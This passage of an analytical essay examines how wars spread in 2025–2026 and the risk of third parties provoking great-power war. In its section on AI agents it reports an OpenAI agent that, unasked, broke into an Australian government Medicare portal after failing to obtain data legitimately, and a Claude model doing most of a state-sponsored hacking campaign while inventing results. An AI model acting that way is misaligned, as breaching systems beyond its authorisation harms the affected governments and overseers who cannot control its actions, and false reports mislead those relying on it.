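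Both of Schelling's reasons for answering a crossed line applied here. The attacks were doing military and economic harm, and leaving them unanswered would have invited more. The secrecy fits Carson's argument that governments hide some of their fighting to keep a war limited, though Iran responded to the refinery attack by firing at Gulf states again.

Missiles alone would quite possibly have brought the four countries into the war, since 952 missiles in under three weeks is a serious attack on any region. But over the same period the UAE faced an average of 89 drones a day as well as 18 missiles. Without the drones, it would have had more interceptors left and more reason to wait. Drones probably shortened the time that the Gulf states could stay out of the war. They would have mattered much less if Iran had not already decided to attack countries with American bases.

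### Countries that stayed out

Iranian weapons also reached several countries that did not join the war. In March, NATO air defences intercepted four missiles that entered or approached Turkish airspace. Iran denied aiming at Turkey, which protested and strengthened its defences. Azerbaijan said that Iranian drones had hit an airport in its Nakhchivan exclave and injured two people. A drone damaged the runway at a British air base in Cyprus, and Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain then promised ships or aircraft to protect the island.

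A drone hit a base in Iraqi Kurdistan on 12 March, killing one French soldier and wounding several others, but France did not join the bombing of Iran. Four days later, America's European allies refused Trump's request to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz by force.

The first death of a foreign soldier is a standard example of a threshold for entering a war, but here it did not bring France in. The French government disagreed with the American decision to attack Iran and had little to gain from joining. One drone strike on a base in Iraq also did not endanger France itself, while Gulf leaders could see their own cities and export terminals burning.

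Saudi Arabia invoked its mutual defence agreement with Pakistan, which sent about 8,000 troops, 16 aircraft and two squadrons of drones to help defend the kingdom. This put the soldiers of a nuclear-armed state within range of Iranian missiles, although Pakistan did not attack Iran.

### Two truces that did not last

Pakistan also mediated between the United States and Iran, which agreed to a two-week ceasefire on 7 April but then failed to reach a settlement in Islamabad. The United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports, while Iran kept restricting traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely on 21 April.

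In early June an American helicopter came down near the strait, and an American official said that an Iranian Shahed drone had hit it. Iran said it had not deliberately targeted the helicopter. An uncrewed boat rescued the crew, and the United States responded with air strikes. Less than a week later the two governments announced a deal, and on 17 June they signed a memorandum to end the war. Both governments wanted the deal and no American had died, but it is hard to say which did more to keep the incident from escalating further.

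Nakhoul (2026) reported in *Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war* that Gulf sources, diplomats and analysts at that point saw the regional balance of power as broadly unchanged and Iran as politically emboldened. Gulf governments had also lost much of their confidence in American protection.

The peace lasted about three weeks. In early July, Iranian forces attacked three commercial ships in the strait. The United States bombed 80 targets in Iran, and the Revolutionary Guards answered with 85 attacks on American and allied military sites around the region. The fighting slowed in August and picked up again in September.

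### Yemen

The Houthis had joined the war on 28 March by firing missiles at Israel. They widened it much further in September by launching an offensive against Yemen's internationally recognised government, which Saudi Arabia supports. In October they began a wave of drone and missile attacks on Saudi Arabia itself.

These attacks mattered more because Iran was restricting the Strait of Hormuz, which left Saudi Arabia relying heavily on its East-West Pipeline to carry crude across the country to the Red Sea. Xinhua's *Houthis claim attacks on Saudi oil, military targets amid intensified fighting* (2026) reports that the Houthis claimed to have sent drones at one of the pipeline's pumping stations and at the oil company Aramco in Riyadh, and a ballistic missile at the export port of Yanbu. Three days later they claimed drone hits on two more pumping stations, according to Xinhua's *Houthis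 claim fresh strikes on Saudi Arabia amid battlefield gains in Yemen* (2026). They offered no proof of damage.

Saudi Arabia was bombing Yemen heavily by then. The Houthi spokesman counted 98 Saudi air and missile strikes in one 24-hour period and 75 in another, Xinhua reported. The Houthis were advancing towards the Bab al-Mandab Strait, at the southern end of the Red Sea, and in mid-November government-aligned forces abandoned their positions overlooking the strait. The withdrawal left the Houthis well placed to threaten the second of the region's two main oil routes.

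The exchanges were still going on late in the month. Al-Monitor's *Yemen's Houthis launch strikes after Saudi coalition's 'special operation'* (2026) describes explosions in Riyadh after the Houthis promised revenge for a raid by the Saudi-led coalition. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi Arabia strikes Houthis in Yemen following drone attack on Riyadh* reports that Saudi Arabia struck Hodeidah, Saada and Amran, and that Britain was increasing its military support for the kingdom. On 29 November the coalition shot down one ballistic missile heading for Riyadh and two heading for the Eastern Region, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Downs Houthi Missiles Headed Towards Riyadh, Eastern Region* (2026).

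Yemen is probably the best example in 2025 and 2026 of cheap weapons helping a local war spread. The Houthis have almost no air force, yet they could attack the capital and oil exports of Saudi Arabia, a much richer neighbour. But Saudi Arabia had been fighting in Yemen since 2015, so the war was already international. The Houthis also used ballistic missiles in many of their attacks on Riyadh, and they took the positions near Bab al-Mandab with infantry.

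### Where the war stood in December 2026

By December the war had settled into something between a truce and full-scale fighting. Trump had promised in October not to resume strikes on Iran before the American midterm elections on 3 November. But American forces carried out several small strikes on Iranian positions near the Strait of Hormuz in November, and Iran launched drones and a few missiles at American radars and bases in Bahrain and Kuwait.

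Most of these exchanges did little damage. In one, Iran said it had used six drones against a single radar. Drones suited this kind of fighting because each side could retaliate without launching a large missile attack. But on 26 November, debris from drones that Kuwait had intercepted killed two Italian technicians at an air-defence station. Italy and Kuwait blamed Iran, but Italy did not go to war either. Iran denied responsibility and proposed a joint investigation.

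Iran and its opponents were no closer to a settlement. *Middle East conflict*, by Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, reports that Trump had ruled out further agreements with Iran, and that Saudi Arabia and Qatar had signed a defence pact. *Iran reports more tanker blasts in Hormuz; Saudi Arabia intercepts Houthi missile*, by Pavithran, Menon and Lacsina, describes new tanker explosions and another missile aimed at Riyadh. Qatar's prime minister, who was trying to mediate, said on 5 December that the talks sometimes reached "a stalemate situation" (Arab News, *Leaders at Doha Forum voice frustration*, 2026).

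### What Russia and China did

Russia and China helped Iran but did not fight for it.

American officials said in March that Russia was giving Iran the positions of American warships and aircraft. Other officials said Russia was also sending drones, including improved versions of the ones Iran had given it. Western intelligence agencies concluded in June that Russian deliveries had helped restore Iran's missile stocks to about three quarters of their pre-war level. In October the Associated Press linked the paths of Russian satellites to attacks by the Houthis and Iraqi militias, including drone attacks on the East-West Pipeline. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 2 December that Russian engineers were helping Iran with rocket engines for intercontinental missiles, though American officials thought a working weapon was still years away.

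China's help to Iran came largely through companies. *The Wall Street Journal* counted about 1,300 shipments of drone and missile parts from China to Iran in the first half of 2026. It also reported that satellite intelligence from China had helped Iran attack a base in Jordan, where three Americans died. Reuters reported that Iran had bought 300 to 400 Chinese shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. The Chinese government denied sending weapons.

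In March, both countries abstained when the UN Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on the Gulf states, so the resolution passed by 13 votes to none. In April, they vetoed a resolution on protecting ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

Neither Russia nor China sent troops. Russia was busy in Ukraine, and its 2025 partnership treaty with Iran contains no promise to defend Iran. China buys oil from both sides of the Gulf and wanted the shipping lanes open. It reportedly helped persuade Iran to accept the April ceasefire, and in September it pressed Iran to restrain the Houthis.

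The United States responded just as carefully. It imposed sanctions on Chinese satellite companies and an oil refinery, and in November it set up a task force to stop weapons from reaching Iran overland or across the Caspian Sea. It did not attack any Russian or Chinese supplier, and Trump publicly played down Russia's help.

By December 2026 the war had drawn in much of the Middle East. It had involved one great power, the United States, from the first day, but it had not become a war between great powers. The third view, that interests determine how far a war spreads, best explains why. Russia and China had many cheap ways to hurt American forces and used some of them, but they did not think Iran was worth a war with the United States.

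### How the wars in Ukraine and Iran affected each other

Weapons and expertise moved between the two wars. Iran had supplied Russia with Shahed drones for use against Ukraine, and Ukrainians learned to shoot them down. When Iran fired the same type at Gulf states, Ukrainian specialists went there to help. In July, Ukraine struck an Iranian ship because of Iran's support for Russia.

Changes in Russia's oil revenue and the American supply of Patriot missiles mattered more. Iran's disruption of the Gulf's oil exports raised oil prices, and the United States temporarily eased its restrictions on Russian oil to bring prices down. Reuters calculated that Russia's main oil tax would bring in about 700 billion roubles in April 2026, up from 327 billion in March. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that the United States fired about 65% of its 2,330 Patriot missiles between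 February and July. Ukraine depends on the same missiles to stop Russian ballistic missiles.

These links made each war harder to end, since Russia was earning more from oil while Ukraine's suppliers were running short. They also meant that Russia and the United States were each helping to kill the other's citizens. This may have encouraged some caution despite the apparent danger, because neither government could call sharing intelligence with an enemy an act of war without condemning its own policy.

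The danger would rise if the two sides' forces met while delivering or intercepting weapons. An American attack on a Russian ship carrying missiles to Iran, for example, would be much harder for Russia to ignore than sanctions.

### The drones over Poland

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, Russia launched more than 400 drones at Ukraine, and around 20 drones entered Poland. Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot down three or four of them. The rest crashed, some far inside the country. Many were Gerberas, cheap decoys that are made largely of foam and plywood and usually carry no explosives.

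Nobody died. The worst damage was to a house in the village of Wyryki, and the Polish newspaper *Rzeczpospolita* reported that a faulty missile from a Polish jet had caused it.

Poland's government called the incursion deliberate. Its prime minister, Donald Tusk, said the country was closer to open conflict than at any time since the Second World War. Russia said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland. Belarus, which some of the drones had crossed, said jamming had sent them off course and that it had warned Poland they were coming. Trump suggested the incursion might have been a mistake, and Polish leaders publicly disagreed.

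A test of NATO's defences fits the evidence better than an accident or an attack. It is unlikely that so many drones got lost on one night, and they kept arriving for about seven hours. An attacker who wanted to do harm would not have sent decoys.

Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which any member can do if it feels threatened. It did not invoke Article 5, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. Two days later NATO announced Eastern Sentry, an operation that brought more fighter jets and air defences to its eastern members. Later that month three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace. NATO aircraft escorted them out without firing, and Estonia also asked for Article 4 consultations.

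This supported the idea that using drones makes restraint easier, since Russia had no dead pilot to avenge. Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty also helped, because it gave Poland's government a serious and visible way to respond without attacking Russia.

A death might not have changed the outcome. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Early reports blamed Russia, but within a day Polish and NATO leaders said it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. NATO did not go to war, because leaders waited long enough to find out whose missile it was and Ukraine plainly had not meant to hit Poland. Europe has not faced the much harder test of a Russian drone killing a Polish family.

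### Stray Ukrainian drones over Finland and the Baltic states

In 2026 most of the incidents further north involved Ukrainian drones. Ukraine was attacking Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland, close to both Finland and Estonia. Russia jams satellite navigation in the area and broadcasts false signals, so some of the drones went off course.

In March a drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, and others came down near Kouvola in south-eastern Finland. Ukraine apologised and blamed Russian jamming. Drones strayed into the region again on the nights of 11 and 27 November, and once more nobody died.

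These incidents were unlikely to lead to war between Ukraine and the countries its drones had entered. Finland and the Baltic states want Ukraine to win, and they saw the drones as a result of Russia's invasion. The reaction would probably have been very different if a hostile state had done the same damage to an Estonian power station.

The more plausible danger was that Russian commanders might suspect a NATO country of letting drones through to attack Russia. A drone that strays over Estonia and then hits a Russian port, for example, arrives from the direction of NATO territory. The commanders would have less reason for suspicion if Estonia and its neighbours regularly tried to shoot such drones down, but the debris can fall on people in those countries.

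Some of the calm was also due to luck. If each stray drone had a 1% chance of killing someone (an invented figure), 100 of them would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one death. Better machine guidance could reduce the number of strays, because a drone that recognises the coastline below does not need satellite signals. This is one of the few ways that more AI in the weapon would probably make a wider war less likely in these cases.

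### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 civilians, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and called for a neutral investigation. Both countries have nuclear weapons.

The fighting began two weeks later and lasted four days.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 May | India attacks nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir, mainly with missiles and guided bombs; the two air forces fight, and India loses several jets by Pakistan's account |
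| 8 May | India sends Israeli-made Harop drones against Pakistani air defences, including near Lahore; by India's count, Pakistan sends 300–400 drones towards 36 places that night |
| 9 May | Drone attacks and heavy shelling continue |
| 10 May | India fires missiles at Pakistani air bases, one of them near the army's headquarters in Rawalpindi; Pakistan attacks Indian bases with missiles and drones; a ceasefire begins that afternoon |

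By the governments' own counts, the fighting killed about 50 people in Pakistan and 20 to 30 in India. Shelling and air strikes killed most of them.

The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan was the first time two nuclear-armed states had attacked each other with large numbers of drones. Analysts disagreed about whether the drones had given both sides a less escalatory way to strike or had escalated the crisis.

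Analysts who see drones as a less escalatory option can point out that India and Pakistan had already used missiles and crewed aircraft before the big drone exchanges began. Both had reasons to strike again after the air battle. Drones let them do so without sending pilots over the border, and killed few people. Neither government had to explain a captured airman, as India did in 2019 when Pakistan shot down one of its jets and showed the pilot on television.

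Analysts who call the use of drones an escalation can cite where the drones flew and what followed. Earlier crises had mostly stayed in or near Kashmir, while these drones flew over major cities. India used some of its drones to attack Pakistani air defences, and Indian officers thought Pakistan was using its own to find Indian radars. An army that sees its radars under attack has good reason to expect bombers or missiles. About a day after the largest drone attacks, India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases.

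The sequence of events fits the second position better, but it doesn't prove that one step caused the other. India's opening attack was larger than anything it had done in 2019, so the crisis might have escalated to attacks on air bases even without drones.

India's most senior military officer, General Anil Chauhan, has since admitted that India lost aircraft on the first day, and said that it corrected its tactics and sent its jets out again two days later. Drones therefore helped to fill the gap while India's air force worked out how to fly safely. Without them, the fighting might have paused long enough for American diplomats to arrange a ceasefire before anyone hit an air base. Or India might have fired its missiles sooner because it had nothing milder to use. Both are plausible, and we can't tell which is right from four days of fighting.

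A drone attack can seem mild to the government that orders it and still frighten the government that finds the drone over an air-defence radar. Analysts who see drones as a lower rung of escalation mostly describe the sender's choice, while those who see them as a step upward mostly describe the receiver's fear, so the two groups disagree less than they seem to.

American officials spent the last two days of the fighting on the phone with both governments, and Trump announced the ceasefire. India insists that the two armies arranged it directly. Fear of nuclear war must have helped, and it also helped that both governments could claim to have won. Pakistan said it had shot down six Indian jets, and India said it had destroyed militant bases and hit Pakistan's airfields.

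No outside power joined the fighting, although both sides used foreign weapons. Pakistan flew Chinese jets and, according to India, Turkish drones. India used French jets, Russian air defences and Israeli drones. An Indian general later said that China had given Pakistan live information during the fighting, which Pakistan denied. None of these suppliers had promised to fight, and neither army was close to collapse, so no supplier had to intervene to save a partner.

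The next crisis may be more complicated because Pakistan signed a mutual defence agreement with Saudi Arabia four months after the ceasefire. Under the agreement, an attack on one country counts as an attack on both. Saudi Arabia was the first to use it. In 2026, Pakistani troops were helping to defend Saudi Arabia against Iran while Pakistan's prime minister carried peace proposals between Tehran and Washington.

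## Whether a third party could provoke a war between great powers

In the crises of 2025 and 2026, governments had their own reasons to join a war or stay out of it. But a third government or an armed group might want two rivals to fight. A catalytic war is a war between two powers that a third party deliberately provokes. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst speeds up a reaction without being changed.

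### A Cold War fear

In the 1950s, American strategists worried that a small nuclear power could provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Hayes (2018) writes in *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* that they mostly had China in mind. Herman Kahn feared that the instigator would suffer least and so end the war relatively stronger. Donald Kobe drew up matrices for each country covering suspicion, retaliation and casualties.

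A small power could also try to draw in a larger one without deception. Time's 1960s essay *Nuclear Proliferation* describes a small power launching a nuclear strike to force a bigger one to defend it. The French had used this possibility to argue for having their own bomb. South Africa later made a milder plan to reveal or test one of its six bombs in an emergency, in the hope that Western governments would step in.

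The same essay describes the deceptive version through the plot of a novel, *Commander-1*, in which China hides bombs in New York, Moscow and other places. The superpowers destroy each other because each blames the other.

Many strategists came to think that a third country's plan to provoke a war between the superpowers would be unworkable. By the time China had nuclear weapons, either superpower could have destroyed it in retaliation, so Chinese leaders would have risked their country's destruction if anyone discovered the plan. Soviet negotiators still took the danger seriously enough in 1970 to propose privately that the superpowers act together against any third country that tried it. The American government saw that the proposal was aimed at China and turned it down.

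Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, raised a more general objection, that war results from decisions rather than accidents. A provocation works only if leaders strike before they know what happened. They would do that only if they saw a huge advantage in going first and thought the rival saw it too. A government whose weapons can survive a surprise attack can wait for better evidence.

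He also distinguished forces prone to accidents from forces prone to accidental war. Keeping armed bombers in the air, for example, might cause more accidents but give their owner less reason to panic at a false alarm. AI could likewise produce many more hoaxes without causing more wars, as long as governments can safely take the time to check them.

The fear that a third party could provoke a war between great powers returned after the Cold War, when the Soviet collapse left nuclear weapons in several new states and India, Pakistan and North Korea built up their own forces. Hayes thinks terrorists may now be the hardest cause of nuclear war for governments to control. Threats of retaliation work badly against a group that has no cities to lose.

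### Johnson's argument

James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, thinks AI makes it plausible again that a third party could provoke a war between great powers. In *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021), he argues that a third party no longer needs its own nuclear weapons, because it can manipulate the information that nuclear-armed governments rely on. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of his later book, points out that anyone with offensive AI could therefore provoke such a war, not just nuclear-armed states.

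His article for the Modern War Institute gives three fictional examples.

| What the third party does | What a government has to believe | Why it might strike before checking | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks two rivals' computer systems so that each blames the other | Its rival did it | It expects a larger attack to follow | The rival, which has been attacked too |
| Spreads false reports that one state is moving its nuclear missiles | The missiles are being readied | It hopes to destroy them before launch | The missiles' owner, or anyone with good satellites |
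| Releases a fabricated video of commanders planning an attack | The video is real | It fears losing its leaders or weapons | The commanders' government, or its own spies |

All three would work only if a government believed the lie, felt too rushed to check it and had no working channel to its rival. A false report about mobile missiles is hard to disprove because the missiles are hard to find. But for the same reason, a first strike would probably miss some of them, so a government that believed the report would still have a strong reason not to attack.

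The fabricated video would fool only an even more credulous government. Generals plan for wars all the time, and a government that saw such a recording would probably ask why its own intelligence services had noticed nothing. It might put its forces on alert, which is dangerous in itself, but attacking a nuclear power is a much bigger step.

The argument is much stronger once a crisis has begun. Tension makes people more willing to believe the worst, makes them think they have less time, and may stop them talking to the other side. Suppose that in peacetime each of the three conditions has an independent one in ten chance of holding when somebody tries a hoax. All three would then hold once in a thousand attempts. If a crisis raised each chance to one in two, all three would hold once in eight. These numbers are invented, and believing the lie doesn't guarantee a war, but they show why the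 same fake could be harmless in peacetime and very dangerous during a crisis.

Johnson accepts that software might expose a fake in time, or diplomats might reassure each other. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (2023), he also calls his arguments "mostly deductive" because there is so little evidence about nuclear escalation. His scenarios are therefore best read as a list of things to guard against, with no indication of how likely each one is.

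### Two hoaxes that reached nuclear-armed governments

In December 2016 a website called AWD News published a false story that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too".

The story was a poor fake that attributed the threat to Moshe Ya'alon, who had left office as Israel's defence minister seven months earlier. The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat* reports that the Israeli defence ministry called the story "entirely false" the next day. Pakistani officials criticised Asif for tweeting without consulting anyone. Meyer's *Fake News, Real Consequences* reports that Asif later deleted the tweet, and warns that the same mistake during a nuclear standoff could be disastrous.

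A senior minister in a nuclear-armed state believed a clumsy false story, and fooling him did not require AI. But he had no reason to hurry and answered with a tweet. Although Pakistan and Israel have no diplomatic relations, a public denial on Twitter ended the matter.

An earlier hoax came closer to what Johnson fears. In November 2008, gunmen from a Pakistan-based group killed 166 people in Mumbai. During the attack, a man called Pakistan's president, pretended to be India's foreign minister and threatened war. The newspaper *Dawn* reported that Pakistan put its air force on high alert. Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, then called the real Indian minister, who said he had not made the call. *Dawn* later reported that the caller was a militant in a Pakistani prison.

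This hoax met two of the three conditions. The president's office believed the call, and the crisis made it seem urgent. It failed because a third government could reach both sides. Cloning a minister's voice is now cheap, so the next caller may be more convincing, but Rice could have exposed even a perfect imitation by contacting both governments.

### The February 2019 crisis

A third party can also provoke fighting between two states without deceiving anyone. On 14 February 2019, a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir. Jaish-e-Mohammed, an armed group based in Pakistan, claimed responsibility. India blamed Pakistan for sheltering the group, and on 26 February Indian aircraft bombed what India called a training camp near Balakot. It was India's first air strike on undisputed Pakistani territory since the 1971 war.

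Pakistan bombed open ground near Indian military sites the next day and said it had missed on purpose. In the air battle that followed, it shot down an Indian jet and captured the pilot. Indian air defences also shot down an Indian helicopter by mistake, killing six airmen and a civilian. Each government then threatened the other with missiles, according to Reuters. Pakistan released the pilot on 1 March and the crisis eased.

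Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, later wrote that an Indian minister had told him Pakistan was preparing nuclear weapons for a strike. By his account, American diplomats needed several hours to convince each government that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Pompeo had reason to exaggerate his own role. If he is broadly right, though, fear of a nuclear attack spread without anyone deliberately causing it, and officials would have been ready to believe a hoax that night.

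People were already sharing many old photographs and clips from a video game as footage of the air strikes. There is no sign that either government acted on them, perhaps because both had better sources. But such fakes can still make the public angrier and a compromise harder to win support for.

The 2019 crisis is the best recent evidence that a small group can start fighting between nuclear-armed states, and the four days of fighting in May 2025 began in a similar way. The 2019 crisis is weaker evidence for Johnson's argument, because India knew which group had attacked it and chose to punish the country where the group was based. It is also unclear whether Jaish-e-Mohammed wanted a war between states. A group hoping to make great powers fight would need a similar quarrel between them to exploit, and few armed groups operate from one great power's territory against another.

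### AI agents in other people's networks

AI is already making it easier to get into foreign computer systems. In September 2025, the American AI company Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its Claude model to break into companies and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes around 30 targets and a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

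Claude did 80–90% of the work in the intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, making perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes. The attackers mostly used tools that anyone can obtain. Claude also made things up, and sometimes reported stolen passwords that didn't work.

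A smaller group could probably now attempt what once took a team of experts, which supports Johnson. The rest of the case supports him less, because people still supplied the intent and they wanted secrets rather than a war. Anthropic also mapped the campaign in ten days, partly because the attackers used its service and it could study their accounts. A group running a published model on its own computers would leave no such records.

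Anthropic did not publish the evidence behind its attribution. The omission matters little for banning accounts, but a government considering retaliation would want to see the evidence. A rival could also easily dismiss an accusation that rested on an American company's word.

In June 2026, an AI agent broke into a foreign government's system when nobody had asked it to. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It did not reach individual medical records, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026).

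Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Australian staff notice the email | 84 |
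| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response. Nobody intended the breach, so it falls outside the definition of catalytic war, but the victim of an intrusion can't tell whether it was deliberate. If the same agent had entered a Chinese government network during a standoff over Taiwan, Chinese officials might reasonably have suspected American intelligence, and the American government might have sincerely denied involvement because it didn't know the source either.

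The long delay was embarrassing but not dangerous in itself, because no one would retaliate for a break-in before discovering it. An attack would be dangerous if its damage were obvious at once but identifying the attacker took three months.

### Why cyberattacks have rarely led to force

So far, governments have shown considerable restraint in responding to cyberattacks. *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), by Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, examined 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 and found that they seldom led to escalation. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage program that wrecked about a thousand of its uranium centrifuges. In 2019 Israel did bomb a building that it said Hamas hackers were using, but the two sides were already exchanging fire that weekend.

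In a survey reported in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against other attacks with the same effects. This suggests that lesser damage is not the only reason cyberattacks provoke less. Schneider had seen similar reluctance to retaliate among the officials and officers who played wargames at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016.

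Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan explain in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023) why cyberattacks are a poor way to escalate. A serious attack takes long preparation, its effects are uncertain and often temporary, and the attacker usually has to keep it secret. A cyberattack can even help avoid escalation. In 2019, the United States responded to Iran's shooting down a US drone with a cyberattack instead of air strikes.

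This is strong evidence against the idea that a hacker could easily start a war, but it has two gaps. First, states carried out nearly all of those 272 operations, and most of those states wanted to avoid a war and chose targets and effects accordingly. Someone who wanted a war would choose differently. Second, the sample is too small to rule out a low risk. Even if none of the 272 operations had led to war, the true chance could be as high as about 1% per operation, and at that rate a few hundred operations would probably cause at least one war.

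AI could weaken some of the reasons for restraint. It shortens the time needed to prepare a cyberattack, and it may let a small group hit many hospitals or power stations at once. Kreps and Schneider's survey respondents tolerated a lot of damage from cyberattacks, but a government facing hundreds of deaths might care less about how the attacker had caused them. But better AI also helps defenders find software flaws before attackers do. The reluctance to answer a hack with a bomb seems to depend partly on the method of attack, which AI doesn't change.

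### Finding out who did it

Governments and companies have become fairly good at attribution.

| Attack | Country blamed | Time until the American government publicly blamed it |
|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures, a film studio, 2014 | North Korea | 25 days |
| WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals, 2017 | North Korea | 7 months |
| NotPetya, which began in Ukraine and spread worldwide, 2017 | Russia | 8 months |
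| Viasat, a satellite network used by Ukraine, 2022 | Russia | 11 weeks |

These times overstate the difficulty because governments often know long before they say anything. They may wait to protect a spy, consult allies or avoid a quarrel.

Investigators have also detected attempts to frame somebody else. In April 2015, hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted Islamist propaganda. Within about two months, French investigators were investigating Russian hackers instead. In 2018, a cyberattack on the Winter Olympics in South Korea contained clues that pointed to North Korea. Researchers showed within weeks that somebody had planted them, and the United States later charged Russian intelligence officers over the attack.

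Some caution is needed, because a false trail that fooled everyone would now be recorded as a correct attribution. The first guess can also be badly wrong. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, somebody broke into American military computers. Officials feared an Iraqi operation, but the intruders were outsiders to the crisis, two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them. American investigators found them within weeks, and the hack did not lead to any bombing.

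AI could make clues about who carried out an attack less useful by helping third parties fake them. Suppose a great power's electricity grid fails during a crisis. Before looking at the evidence, its analysts think there is a 75% chance that a rival is responsible and a 25% chance that a third party is. They then find a clue in the attack code that appears in 80% of the rival's attacks and that third parties manage to fake in 5% of theirs. The clue is 16 times as likely if the rival did it, so the odds that the rival is responsible rise from 3 to 1 to 48 to 1, or about 98%. If AI lets third parties fake the clue in 80% of their attacks too, the clue is equally likely whoever did it, and the analysts' estimate should stay at 75%.

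A government that understands this will be slower to retaliate once fakes become common. But it may keep trusting the old clue, or its leaders may treat 75% as good enough because they already dislike the suspect. Real evidence also loses value, so an innocent rival may find it harder to prove its innocence.

Besides studying code, however, intelligence services intercept messages, recruit informants and watch hackers from inside the hackers' own networks. A third party would have to deceive them through all of these sources at once, and keep doing so while the victim's best analysts worked on nothing else. That is much harder than fooling a minister with a website. Cheap fakes are therefore more likely to mislead leaders for a few hours than for months, and the main danger is what leaders do during those hours.

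### Remedies

Shared attribution would help most in deciding whom to accuse. When a torpedo sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* in March 2010, killing 46 sailors, South Korea invited experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and neutral Sweden to join the investigation. The investigators took about eight weeks to blame North Korea, and South Korea responded with trade restrictions rather than force. But China and Russia did not endorse the finding. Allies' joint statements about cyberattacks also convince friendly countries more than the accused.

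Rivals can prevent a catalytic war by establishing that the attacker was probably neither of them, even if they can't agree on who it was. Two governments that had each been attacked could compare dates and a few technical details without revealing much about their defences. AI companies could help too, since their records sometimes show who was using a model, or that one of the company's own agents was responsible. A duty to warn the affected government within days would have been far more useful to Australia than the email it received after 83 days.

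Verified channels help governments judge whether a message is genuine. The hotline that the American and Soviet governments set up in 1963 carried written messages rather than voices to reduce misunderstandings, a choice that also looks wise now that AI can imitate voices. In 2013 the United States and Russia added a direct line for cyber incidents. These channels work only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The Modern War Institute article recommends better authentication codes and backup systems, and NTI's *Dr. James Johnson on How AI is Transforming Nuclear Deterrence* recommends regular talks between rivals, because officials who know each other's voices, habits and procedures are harder to impersonate.

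Delay is the most valuable of the three because it gives the other two time to work. A country's promise to wait is unreliable if it could lose its forces by waiting. Submarines, shelters and dispersed aircraft make the promise easier to keep. The great powers already have nuclear forces that could survive most surprise attacks, so a hoax alone would probably not make them fire. Their airfields and satellites are more exposed, so they are more likely to start a conventional war by mistake than a nuclear one. Arms Control Today also suggests that other nuclear powers should copy the American "failsafe review", a search for weaknesses that could lead to a mistaken launch, including false warnings of attack.

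Even if both governments wait, they may do so on high alert. Schelling saw that each would be afraid to relax first, and proposed that they plan to stand down in stages, with observers to confirm it. In 1960 an observer could watch bombers return to their hangars, but it would be much harder to confirm that a warehouse full of drones, or a team with access to the other side's power grid, had stood down.

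## Whether machine speed leaves leaders time to stop

A government can wait for better evidence only if its weapons do not fire in the meantime. Some analysts fear a "flash war", a term the American defence analyst Paul Scharre popularised. In such a war, two hostile forces each let software decide when to fire because a person would be too slow. The programs react to each other, and the fighting grows within seconds, before anyone on either side understands how it began.

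### One exchange, second by second

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) imagine a severe political crisis in which rival swarms of autonomous drones operate close together. The software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack, and a swarm that responds late may be destroyed before it can fire. The software could start the shooting by mistaking a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame.

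On the border between Norvia and Sudria, it might go like this. The timings are invented.

| Time after the glint | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Sunlight flashes off a Sudrian drone, and Norvian software classifies it as a rocket launch |
| 0.5 seconds | The Norvian swarm scatters and starts jamming |
| 1 second | Sudrian software classifies the scattering and jamming as the start of an attack, and fires |
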